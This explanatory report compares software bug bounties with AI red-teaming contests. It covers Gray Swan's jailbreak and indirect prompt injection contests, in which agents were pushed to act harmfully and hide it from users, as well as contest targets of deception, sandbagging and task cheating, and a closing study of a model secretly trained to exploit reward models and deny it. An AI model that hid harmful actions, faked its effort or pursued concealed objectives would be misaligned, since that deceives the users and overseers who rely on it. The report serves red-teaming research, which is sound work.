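Companies also hire outsiders for penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system and report how they did it. *Ethical Hacking for IoT Security* (Ding, Limon De Jesus and Janssen, 2019) reports that one or two people typically do the work in a limited period and usually charge by the hour regardless of the result. Ding and colleagues conclude that bounties, which can run continuously, are more effective and efficient. They based this on earlier literature and interviews with security experts, and did not have a crowd and a hired team test the same product.

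Smart contracts, the programs that control money on blockchains, offer a closer comparison. Developers often pay an auditor to review a contract's code and then open the same code to an audit contest, in which anyone can compete for a prize pool. Whichever review comes second has fewer flaws left to find, so it looks less effective than it is. Suppose the code has 20 flaws, and the auditor and the crowd would each find any given flaw half the time, independently. The auditor finds ten on average, and the developer fixes them. The crowd then finds five of the remaining ten, so it looks half as good as the auditor although the two are equally capable.

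A fair test would give both groups the same version of the code and the same list of what counts as a flaw, then grade all the findings on one severity scale. Otherwise a contest that accepts hundreds of minor issues could appear to beat an auditor who was paid to look only for ways to steal funds.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024, Google substantially raised the rewards in its main bounty program for the first time since 2013. The maximum for its most sensitive services (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive services did not change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 957 distinct flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024.

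After the reward increase, Google received reports of an average of 48.3 flaws a month, up 37% from 35.4. It is unclear how much of that rise the higher rewards caused. When Wang and colleagues fitted separate trends to the months before and after the change, they estimated a jump of about ten flaws a month in July, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of eight to a rise of 28.

Google also launched a separate program for its Cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted more reports. Excluding the Cloud flaws, the total did not rise. That result may understate the effect of the rewards, because a large grant in December drew some of the best hunters away from the remaining program.

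The evidence is stronger for the flaws Google most wanted. Economists measure such responses by elasticity, which here is the percentage change in flaws found divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of flaws found. The table gives the estimates, with the Tier 0 monthly counts calculated from that tier's share of all flaws.

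| Kind of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Tier 0 flaws rose from roughly one every three months to three a month. The exact elasticity is very uncertain because the numbers are small, but the jump in Tier 0 flaws in July was statistically significant. The share of flaws in ordinary Google applications fell by about half. Hunters evidently moved toward the better-paid targets, as they would in the earlier example with two search areas.

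But Tier 0 refers to where a flaw is, not how severe it is. The average payment for flaws of high or critical severity more than tripled, while the number found rose by only 55%. The increase in exceptionally good reports is also hard to interpret, because people may write up the same flaw more carefully for a larger reward. These results are encouraging for an AI developer that wants to direct people toward a particular system or kind of harm, but less so for one that hopes to get many more severe findings of every kind by raising all its rewards.

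The additional flaws cost Google about $11,500 each, because it also paid more for flaws that it would have received anyway. Multiplying the monthly number of flaws by the average reward gives spending of about $53,000 a month before the change and $202,000 after it, an increase of about $149,000 for 13 more flaws. If we assign the whole increase to the three additional Tier 0 flaws, they cost just under $50,000 each, which may still be a good price for a flaw that could let someone take over a Google account. A sponsor could avoid some of the expense by raising rewards only for the findings it most lacks, as Google partly did.

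Higher rewards did not noticeably increase the number of newcomers per month. People who had taken part before the increase found more of the Tier 0 flaws, but a small group of new hunters was unusually productive. None of the most productive newcomers had moved from Google's other bounty programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws incidentally or hunt as a hobby, so money hardly affects how many they report, whereas professionals go where the pay is best. Google may therefore have drawn some of the additional work away from another company's program.

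This only partly fits the theory of entry. A larger prize did attract more effort, but mainly from a few skilled people. They may matter most to a developer looking for a rare failure, and a count of new sign-ups would not have shown their arrival.

### The early burst

A new bounty program usually receives many reports soon after it opens. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that the rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to

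1 ÷ t^0.4,

where t is the time since launch. By week 32, this formula gives a quarter of the first week's rate. After a year, it gives about a fifth. The decline is steep at first and then very slow, so an old program can keep producing finds for years.

Some programs did not follow the curve. Twitter received reports at a nearly constant rate, and the Russian social network VKontakte had its busiest period months after launch. Walshe and Simpson saw an early burst in only four of the six programs they plotted.

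Bug hunters who had found the flaws that suited their skills did better by trying those skills on another company's software. Maillart and colleagues took the total reward a hunter had earned after k flaws and multiplied it by the chance of finding that many. Within one program, the result fell in proportion to k^−0.45, so by the tenth flaw it was about a third of its value at the first. Across all programs together, it rose slowly.

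New programs also took attention away from existing ones. Each additional program launched in a month was associated with 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports at each existing program. A sponsor can therefore receive fewer reports because someone else has opened a more attractive bounty, even if its own software is no safer.

Doubling the number of hunters in a bounty program was associated with about 2.14 times as many flaws found. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for the theory that each person brings a different combination of skills and can find flaws that others would miss. They recommend that sponsors recruit new people instead of concentrating on keeping the old ones, and they criticize Uber for using its bounty to select hunters to hire. But part of the association could arise because software with many easy flaws attracts more hunters.

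They also suggest drawing attention to major software updates, or temporarily raising rewards, to create another burst. An AI developer could do the same whenever it releases a model or changes its safeguards. But the public burst comes after launch. The browser researchers recommended giving bounty hunters more reason to test development releases, so they would find flaws before most users received the code.

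A reward can also rise automatically. Under a scheme that the security economist Andy Ozment proposed, it starts at R₀ and grows by a fixed amount ε per unit of time until someone claims it:

R(t) = R₀ + εt.

Suppose an AI developer offers $25,000 for finding a flaw and adds $5,000 a week until someone reports it. Only the first person to report the flaw is paid, so hunters who wait for a larger reward risk losing it. If nobody has claimed the reward after 35 weeks, it has reached $200,000, which is much better evidence of safety than an unclaimed $25,000 prize. But someone who finds the flaw early and expects few rivals may keep it secret for months while the reward grows, leaving the model exposed.

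### Duplicates and disputes

Bounty programs usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021), in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, cite an earlier estimate that 30–40% of submissions are duplicates. The browsers' rediscovery rates of 4% to 12% measure the share of flaws reported more than once, not the share of reports that are duplicates. The two figures can be consistent because a few obvious flaws can produce most of the duplicates. Suppose hunters report 90 flaws once each and another ten flaws six times each. Only 10% of the flaws have been rediscovered, but 50 of the 150 reports, or 33%, are duplicates.

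Duplicate reports reduce bug hunters' income. If 35% of a hunter's otherwise valid reports earn nothing because someone else reported the flaws first, rewards have to be 54% higher to make up the loss. The company also has to read each duplicate, identify the underlying flaw and explain why it won't pay.

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 159 hunters to rate the problems they faced. Slow or missing replies ranked first, dissatisfaction with decisions about their reports second, and duplicates fourth. Some of the 24 hunters interviewed blamed duplicates on companies that took too long to fix known flaws, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. Some said that being added to the original report reassured them, even without a reward, because they could see that it existed.

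Disputes can also keep a company from learning about flaws. Two interviewees said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument about whether it was within the program's scope. This is a particular danger for AI bounties, where participants and judges may disagree about whether an answer is harmful enough to count.

Hunters rated money as the top benefit of bounty work and learning second. They rated reputation second to last, although TopCoder's members valued their public ratings. Most respondents did not make a living from bounties. Of the 115 who reported their yearly bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000 and 12 earned at least $75,000. Several interviewees kept other jobs because bounty income was irregular.

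Hunters learn from published reports, which can lead to more duplication. One interviewee said that after an attack becomes public, everyone tries "to score the same issue on different programs." This is useful when several companies have the same unfixed flaw, but a burst of reports may come from one method spreading quickly, with few people looking for anything new.

Working in teams could reduce the waste. Cuevas and colleagues held focus groups with the top five of the 18,201 teams that solved at least one problem in picoCTF, an online security competition. The teams divided problems by specialty, which helped them avoid duplicating work, even though some members had never worked together before. Dividing the work was easier than it would be in an open-ended search, because the competition had known answers and labeled categories. Still, a bounty that lets people register as teams and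 split rewards could get some of the coordination of a hired group while drawing on many more people.

### AI-written reports

AI tools have changed the economics of bounties by making reports much easier to write. Models of contest entry assume that people must put effort into a search before they have a chance at the prize. Someone who asks a chatbot to invent a plausible flaw can skip the search. If generating and submitting the report costs a few cents, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1,000 reward makes it worthwhile.

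Wang and colleagues write that AI tools produced a flood of worthless reports in 2025, which increased the load on reviewers "sometimes to a critical degree." The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their cash bounty in January 2026 because poor submissions, many of them AI-generated, were overburdening them.

Worthless reports can quickly raise the cost of checking. Suppose a program receives 100 reports a month, 20 of them valid, and every report takes two hours to check. Reviewers spend ten hours per valid report. If another 300 worthless reports arrive that month, reviewers spend 40 hours per valid report. At $100 an hour, the cost rises from $1,000 to $4,000 per valid report, close to the average reward Google paid after its increase.

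Good hunters suffer too, because reviewers take longer to answer them, and slow replies were already the hunters' main complaint. A company can require a record of valid reports, charge a refundable deposit or accept only people it has invited, but each of these also excludes some unknown outsiders. For software, requiring a working demonstration that a computer can check is less restrictive. An AI developer can similarly ask for a prompt and run it many times before a person reads the report, though someone still has to judge whether the model's answers are dangerous.

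AI tools can help people find real flaws as well. Google's program drew more newcomers in 2025, and the number who found at least one real flaw in their first six months also grew. Wang and colleagues think better AI tools may have made it easier to get started, but the growth could also be a delayed response to the higher rewards. Tier 0 finds and exceptionally good reports appeared to taper off late in the year, perhaps because hunters had found many of the accessible high-value flaws in 2024.

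AI products were attractive new targets. After Google added them to its bounty for abuse risks in 2025, they accounted for most of the additional high-quality reports in the bounty programs whose rewards had not changed. This resembles the early burst of reports in other new programs.

If AI tools keep reducing the effort a real search takes, the theory of entry predicts that the same reward will support more real searches. But the developer can run the same tools on its own product, so a crowd's contribution would depend more on knowledge and ideas that the tools don't supply.

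### What carries over to AI models

The incentives in software bounties probably apply to AI models too. People who attack AI models also choose among targets and resent unpaid work, and a few of them are likely to be much more productive than the rest. A developer should expect a burst of findings when it opens a model to the public, and should expect attackers to turn to a competitor that offers more. It should also budget for judging reports, especially when attackers can generate thousands of them automatically.

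The comparison with software is weakest on repair. An engineer who finds the faulty line of code can often remove a software flaw completely, and reports that trace back to that line are duplicates. An AI model's behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted together in training. Developers can train the model to refuse the reported prompt and similar ones, but that may only make the failure less frequent. If further training cuts an attack's success rate from one in ten to one in a hundred, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

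This makes it hard to decide what counts as a new finding. If a slightly different prompt works after the repair, the sponsor could call it a duplicate, evidence that the repair failed, or a new failure mode. Calling it a duplicate discourages people from testing repairs, but paying the full reward for every variation encourages them to keep making small changes. The sponsor could instead pay a smaller, fixed amount for breaking a repair and reserve the main reward for a different kind of failure. Separate safeguards, such as classifiers, are somewhat easier to treat like software because the developer can change them without retraining the main model.

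A decline in reports is also harder to interpret for AI than for software. In software, it can mean that hunters have moved elsewhere, that only harder flaws remain, or both. If an AI developer's repairs are incomplete, reports may stop mainly because people have lost interest or expect the sponsor to reject similar attacks. The developer can check whether flaws remain by running old attacks, and variations on them, against each new version of the model.

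Some AI failures occur at random in ordinary use. Maillart and colleagues cite a rule from software testing that showing a failure rate of one in a billion requires about a billion tests. Suppose a model behaves dangerously once in a million ordinary conversations. A crowd that holds 50,000 conversations has only a 5% chance of seeing the failure, yet a product with a billion conversations would produce about 1,000 cases. Automated testing is far better suited to finding such failures. Bounty hunters have a better chance of finding a failure that is rare because triggering it takes an unusual idea, but that happens reliably once someone tries that idea.

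## What competitions on AI models have found

A software bounty usually accepts any serious flaw, but most competitions on AI models tell entrants exactly what to make a model do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 public challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. A few other organizers have asked for failures nobody had described. Those contests take more work to judge, but they come closer to testing whether a crowd can find what a developer's staff would miss.

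### Contests with named targets

According to Gray Swan, 631 people made 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models in its first competition, held in September and October 2024 with $40,000 in prizes. The company's chief executive told Kahn that entrants jailbroke some models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled entrants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

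The Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025 was much larger, with a prize pool of $171,800. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models, and that over 60,000 succeeded. The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with its own agent, tools and forbidden outcome. In one, entrants had to get a sales agent to break a $35 cap on the price of a vial of insulin by selling at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. Every model failed repeatedly across the target behaviors.

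Gray Swan held a contest on indirect prompt injection in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, entrants had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

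| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Entrants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money per attempt | About 10 cents | About 15 cents |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

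A contest is the cheapest way for a sponsor to get a large number of attempts by people. At an assumed $50 an hour, $171,800 would pay for about 3,400 hours of work by hired testers, who would have to make more than 500 attempts an hour to match the crowd's total.

Gray Swan has since repeated the injection contest, with further rounds in early 2026, April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report describes the $300,000 contest that began in October as testing agents in the software that companies use in production. In November 2026, Gray Swan ran a challenge called Hazard Hunt on 24 models. Between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. This range is similar to the one a year earlier, but the models and tasks had changed, so the comparison does not show whether models in general had become safer.

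Contests with named targets work well for comparing models, because many people attack every model under the same rules. CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help users choose among models. It also values contests because attackers keep changing their methods, so a fixed set of old attacks soon becomes a poor test. Neither advantage depends on finding a failure the organizers had not thought of.

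### Why thousands of successes can mean few failures

The 2025 challenge had 22 models and 44 scenarios, or at most 968 combinations, so the 62,000 successes average at least 64 per combination. The rules on Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* page let each entrant score only once per combination. An entrant therefore couldn't earn more points by repeating a trick there, but other entrants could still score with it.

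In the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Discovery usually slows in software bounties, which pay only for new flaws. Contest organizers normally leave the model unchanged and pay the next entrant for the same failure, so successes can accumulate steadily even after people stop learning anything new. Successes against several models rose faster for a while, possibly because entrants were reusing an effective method.

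One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all submitted by one person, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zou and colleagues likewise found an attack that, with only small changes, succeeded in 58% of the 2025 scenarios on one model and in at least a third of them on four others.

The injection contest's figures exclude duplicates, but only exact copies of an attack on the same model in the same scenario, so an attack with one character changed counted as new. To see how many approaches people had used, the researchers had a language model describe the strategies in every submission. They grouped the more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, then condensed those into 27 strategies.

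Neither 1,000 nor 27 is the number of failure modes, because several strategies might exploit one weakness in a model, and one broad strategy might exploit several. Zou and colleagues say that most of the successful attacks in their contest were highly specific to one model and scenario, so the total was not just a few tricks repeated thousands of times. But until someone has sorted the successful attacks, their number is a very poor measure of coverage.

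Confusing the two can lead a developer to build a weaker defense. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack programs against the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model to resist each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks against the most effective of these attacks. The other copy failed in no more than 11 of 40 tasks against any of them.

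A gap of eight tasks could be luck, but the larger collection also produced the worse defense in two of the researchers' three other comparisons. The researchers think this is partly because the programs kept rewording a few successful tricks. Both programs had checks meant to ensure variety, but the checks measured differences in wording. The researchers built a system that gives the attacking program an extra reward for succeeding with a technique it has not used before, and a contest organizer could pay people the same way.

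A large number of entrants can also be misleading. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, about a third of the entrants. A company that sponsors a contest with 464 entrants may therefore get most of the effective work on its model from a few people, as Google did when it raised its bug rewards.

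This makes contests useful for recruitment. Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute promised fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most successes in the 2025 challenge, and Gray Swan now invites top performers to join its testing work for clients. But Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

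Some successful attacks are also far more informative than others. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, had success rates of 44% to 81% on each of the others. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. For a company with a well-defended model, a few dozen successful attacks on a similar model could be more useful than thousands on weak ones.

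### What the organizers' scenarios leave out

An entrant who noticed another kind of failure in the insulin scenario, such as the agent inventing a safety warning, would have earned nothing unless it also matched one of the listed targets. The contest's records might contain many such failures, but entrants had no reason to point them out. The range of failures a contest covers therefore depends first on what its scenario writers can imagine.

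Good organizers can use that power to direct a crowd toward a neglected problem. Dziemian and colleagues say they ran the first large-scale study of prompt injections that stay hidden from the user. Their contest produced thousands of examples, which would have been expensive to collect any other way. The crowd showed how often the problem occurred and in what forms, but the organizers had already identified it.

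The format also excluded attacks that build up over several exchanges, because entrants controlled one fixed piece of text and the agent then had a single turn. The organizers asked companies to turn off the separate filters they normally run alongside their models. Entrants also had it easier than a real attacker because they could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. The results describe the models' own resistance under those conditions, which may differ a good deal from that of a finished product.

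Even within the scenarios, an absence of successes is weak evidence. Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results. It faced about 12,000 attempts across the 37, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of success, all 324 would still fail about 5% of the time. Entrants did not spread their attempts evenly, and many probably tried similar things, so the chance of success in some of the unbroken scenarios could be higher than 0.9%.

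The 2025 challenge's prize structure reinforced the emphasis on quantity. Of the $171,800 in prize money, $131,000 depended on how many successes an entrant had. Part of that came from $15,000 pools, each split equally among up to 15,000 successes, so a success could be worth as little as $1 from its pool. Getting a homework helper to do a student's whole assignment earned the same credit as extracting confidential records. Another $25,800 went to bonuses of $300 for the first person to achieve every target in a weekly round on a particular model. These bonuses rewarded persistence with one model, but $300 is little pay for several days of work on the hardest model.

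Only $10,000 went to people who had to choose their own targets. It rewarded entrants who found harmless requests that a model wrongly refused, and each person's examples had to be meaningfully different from one another. The organizers mostly paid for volume, rather than variety, when they wanted examples of dangerous behavior.

A contest can give more credit for solving problems that few others solve, without its organizers having to predict which problems those will be or how much more they should be worth. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a contest with a $10,000 prize pool in which each level combined a scenario, a model and a defense. Teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few other teams solved. But the bonus for rarely solved levels can only spread teams across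 the levels that the organizers have built.

### Contests for failures nobody had described

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran in 2022, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The organizers, who included Ian McKenzie and Ethan Perez, left entrants to find where this happened. Because the organizers had specified what to look for, they could use a familiar method to judge failures they had not seen before. They scored models of different sizes, including private models that entrants could not use, on each entrant's test questions.

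The prize pool was $250,000, with a top prize of $100,000, second prizes of $20,000 and third prizes of $5,000. Nearly a hundred submissions arrived over two rounds. The organizers awarded eleven third prizes, totaling $55,000, but no top or second prizes, which required stronger evidence that a failure was general and important. They traced the eleven winning tasks to four likely causes, such as a model's tendency to repeat a familiar text when the instructions call for a changed version. That works out to about $14,000 per cause, which is much closer to a cost per failure mode than the $2.80 per success in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge.

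Later models reversed most of the trends. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the eleven tasks on a model trained with five times as much computing as any used in the prize. Performance continued to fall with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell at first and then recovered as models grew larger. One winning task asked whether a bet had been a good decision when its outcome suggested the opposite. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got every question in that task right, although the company's earlier models had done worse as they grew.

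The winners found real failures in the models of 2022 that a developer would have wanted to know about before releasing one, but they did not find reliable evidence about what larger models would do. A sponsor that wants to forecast how future systems will behave should hold back part of the prize until somebody has tested the finding on a later model.

The DEF CON hacker conference held both kinds of contest in successive years. In 2023, about 2,200 people each spent up to 50 minutes testing eight models, choosing from 21 challenges written by the organizers. They held more than 17,000 conversations, and judges accepted about 2,700 as successful. Fifty minutes is enough to show that many members of the public can make a model misbehave, but probably too short to pursue an unusual idea that does not work at first.

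For the 2024 event, the organizers dropped the list of challenges and opened a bounty on OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The 495 participants could report anything that the model's documentation did not warn users about. A panel from the institute judged each report on its significance, evidence and consistency, and paid for those that showed the documentation needed to change. Participants therefore needed a collection of examples, rather than one shocking answer, to support a claim about how the model behaved in general.

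A model's documentation is a good standard for judging a failure that nobody has named, because the developer has already stated there what the model is for and what its limits are. But the standard depends on the developer's candor. If the developer warns vaguely of every possible problem, or promises nothing, people have little to report.

In August 2025, OpenAI ran a $500,000 challenge on the competition website Kaggle to find flaws in its new model gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI asked for previously unreported vulnerabilities and suggested areas such as deception, cheating on assigned tasks and deliberately doing badly on tests. Each team could submit up to five distinct findings. Judges from several AI companies and research organizations considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the finding was new, whether others could reproduce it and how useful the team's method was.

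The limit of five gave teams the opposite incentive from a leaderboard of total successes. A team with fifty variations on one weakness could submit that weakness only once, so it would do better to spend its remaining time looking for another. Entrants could also see much more than they can in most public contests. Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so teams could run it on their own machines, examine its chain of thought and repeat a test thousands of times without paying OpenAI.

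That openness made the contest a poor way to prevent harm from this model. OpenAI launched the contest at about the same time as the model, and it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The findings could still help OpenAI and other developers with later models.

### How judging decides what people find

When a contest names its targets, a computer can do most of the judging. In the injection contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with 7 as the pass mark. Contests of this size would hardly be possible without automated graders. Entrants submitted 67,634 attacks, and paying a person $50 an hour to spend five minutes on each would have cost about $280,000, or seven times the prize pool.

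Small grading errors matter a great deal when real successes are rare. Suppose entrants submit 10,000 attacks, of which 20 reveal a genuine failure, and the grader correctly judges 99% of the attacks that work and 99% of those that don't. It will accept about 20 genuine successes and 100 false ones, so about five out of six accepted results will be wrong. Instant feedback can make this worse, because entrants who can see which answers pass may learn to satisfy the grader without getting the model to do what the organizers had in mind. After the 2025 challenge, Zou and colleagues screened attacks with a stricter automated judge before selecting them for a permanent test.

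Entrants in the 2025 challenge could ask experts from the British and American government institutes to review a rejected attack. The institutes did not make the models, so they had less reason than a developer to deny that something was a failure. But appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because entrants don't appeal when the grader wrongly accepts their work. An organizer also has to check a random sample of accepted entries, or wrongly accepted ones will inflate the total.

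Strict rules on repeatability, such as OpenAI's minimum success rate for prompt injections, exclude real failures along with flukes. In another of its challenges, Gray Swan required an attack to succeed in all of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. An attack that works half the time has a 3% chance of passing five independent tests. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work a second time. A real attacker could try again, so an organizer might do better to run each attack twenty times and pay according to how often it works.

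The way an organizer counts attempts can also change the reported success rate. The injection contest's 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because entrants could see how the model responded before deciding whether to submit an attack. Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7% for the 2025 challenge because they divided successes by user sessions, each of which can include several attempts. Successes made up only about 3.4% of the challenge's 1.8 million attempts. Rates from two contests are comparable only if both use the same definition.

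Severity is the hardest thing to judge. Contests with named targets usually avoid the question by giving every target the same value. Others leave it to the judges' taste. In 2025, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed its judges. Such prizes encourage originality but could reward an amusing failure over a dangerous one. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks is meant to be more exact, but it covers only help with cyberattacks.

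Official categories do not necessarily settle disputes. In October 2024, the US standards institute NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia, after an online qualifying round open to the public. Participants used NIST's list of AI risks to test several companies' systems. *Wired* reported in 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, but that some of the risk categories were too loosely defined to be useful. If experts cannot agree on how to categorize a finding, they are unlikely to agree on how much to pay for it.

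Open-ended contests need expensive judges to decide whether each finding is new, real and harmful. Suppose 500 teams submit three findings each to a contest like OpenAI's, and two experts each spend two hours on every finding at $150 an hour. The review would cost $900,000, nearly twice the prize pool. Screening out four-fifths of the entries first would reduce that to $180,000. But a quick screen selects entries that resemble typical good ones, so it is most likely to reject the strange findings that justify holding an open contest. AI-written entries increase both the need for screening and the risk of this mistake.

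The organizers of the 2024 DEF CON event included staffing among their published lessons for companies that accept reports of AI flaws. Contests can reduce reviewers' workload by requiring entrants to submit a data set and a test that anyone can run. The Inverse Scaling Prize did this successfully, though the requirement probably discouraged people who could spot a failure but not write the code to measure it.

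### Paying teams before they compete

Amazon combined a contest with research grants in the first Nova AI Challenge, which ended in 2025. It chose ten university teams and gave each $250,000 and computing credits. Five teams built coding assistants that were meant to refuse malicious requests and write secure code, and the other five built automated systems to attack them. The best attacking team, from Purdue University, and the best defending team, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, each won another $250,000. The runner-up on each side won $100,000.

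Teams received $2.5 million of the $3.2 million in cash as grants, regardless of how they did. An attacking team with the same chance as its rivals could expect only $70,000 in prize money, which would not support several students for the months the contest lasted. The grants solved that problem, as DARPA's payments to finalists had in the Cyber Grand Challenge. The grants also let teams try methods that might fail, and the prizes gave them a reason to work hard.

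The teams met in a series of tournaments, so the defenders could repair their assistants between tournaments and the attackers could look for flaws the repairs had missed. Most public contests test a model once, and the developer has to find out later whether a fix works. Because a model that refuses everything is easy to defend, Amazon also scored the defenders on whether their assistants remained useful.

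The trade-off for these advantages was a much smaller field of competitors. Amazon had to choose its five attacking teams from written applications, before any had found anything. The Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's first rankings could not have applied, since only university teams were eligible. The challenge also focused on secure programming, where a computer can check many of the results. Funding five teams to look for failures in any area would have raised the same judging problems that OpenAI faced, although Amazon could have examined each team's findings closely because there were only five teams.

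## What hired and internal teams can test that a crowd cannot

Most contest entrants have roughly the same access to a finished model as a customer. A developer's own staff, and the outsiders it trusts, can also test a model before release, turn off its safeguards, examine its internal workings and read records of what it has done. Some failures show up only with that kind of access, so a larger crowd would still miss them.

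### What closer access adds

The table lists six ways a hired or internal team can have closer access to a model than the public can. Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.

| Closer access | What it helps testers find | Could a vetted bounty offer it? | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Failures the developer can still fix before launch | Yes, for a short period before release | People who cannot start at once |
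| Versions without safeguards | What the model does when its filters fail | Yes, on computers the sponsor controls | People with no track record |
| Model weights | Internal signs of behavior that the model's answers hide | Only through a connection that prevents copying, unless the weights are public | Most people without research training |
| Training data | Where a behavior came from, and what else the same data may have taught | In part, through a search tool | Most outsiders, because of privacy and trade secrets |
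| Logs of internal use | Failures during long, real tasks | Only for records the developer selects | Nearly everyone |
| Subjects where a correct answer is dangerous | Whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon | Yes, and two developers have done it | People without credentials or known results |

Confidentiality agreements already let some bounties offer part of the access that hired teams have. In 2025 Anthropic gave invited participants early access to a safeguard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It started with people from the previous year's program and later moved participants to a program for Claude Opus 4. Newcomers could apply if they were experienced red teamers or had shown they could find jailbreaks. OpenAI asks applicants to its biosafety bounty for their affiliation and experience. Both policies favor applicants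 who resemble the people already taking part.

Vetting is worthwhile if the access it allows makes each remaining searcher much more likely to find a failure. Suppose an open contest has 1,000 independent searchers, each with a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and vetting would cut the field to 50. The open contest has a 63% chance of finding the failure. To match that, each vetted searcher needs a chance of about 2%, so the additional access has to make them 20 times as effective. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of about 20, so removing such a filter might be just enough for a sponsor that wants to study the model underneath, but a week's head start on the finished product would not be enough. The access has to help even more if the vetted searchers share blind spots.

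The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking something or being hacked, 50 people have a 5% chance of at least one leak, and 1,000 people have a 63% chance. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May attackers probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) limits knowledge of a developer's unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a code name. A bounty with hundreds of members could not follow a rule like that.

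Weights and training data are harder to share than an early version of a product. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a company is unlikely to send the weights to strangers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of an auditing team, at the company's office, or having an AI system summarize material that outsiders are not allowed to read. A bounty could use either method. But few people would spend weeks in someone else's office for a chance at a prize, so the sponsor would probably have to pay them for their time, which would make them contractors.

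### Finding an objective that researchers had planted

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a flaw and asked four teams to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training. One such error was giving a recipe a higher score if it contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these errors and not to admit it when asked. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to produce whatever reward models scored highly, even when that made the answer worse for the user.

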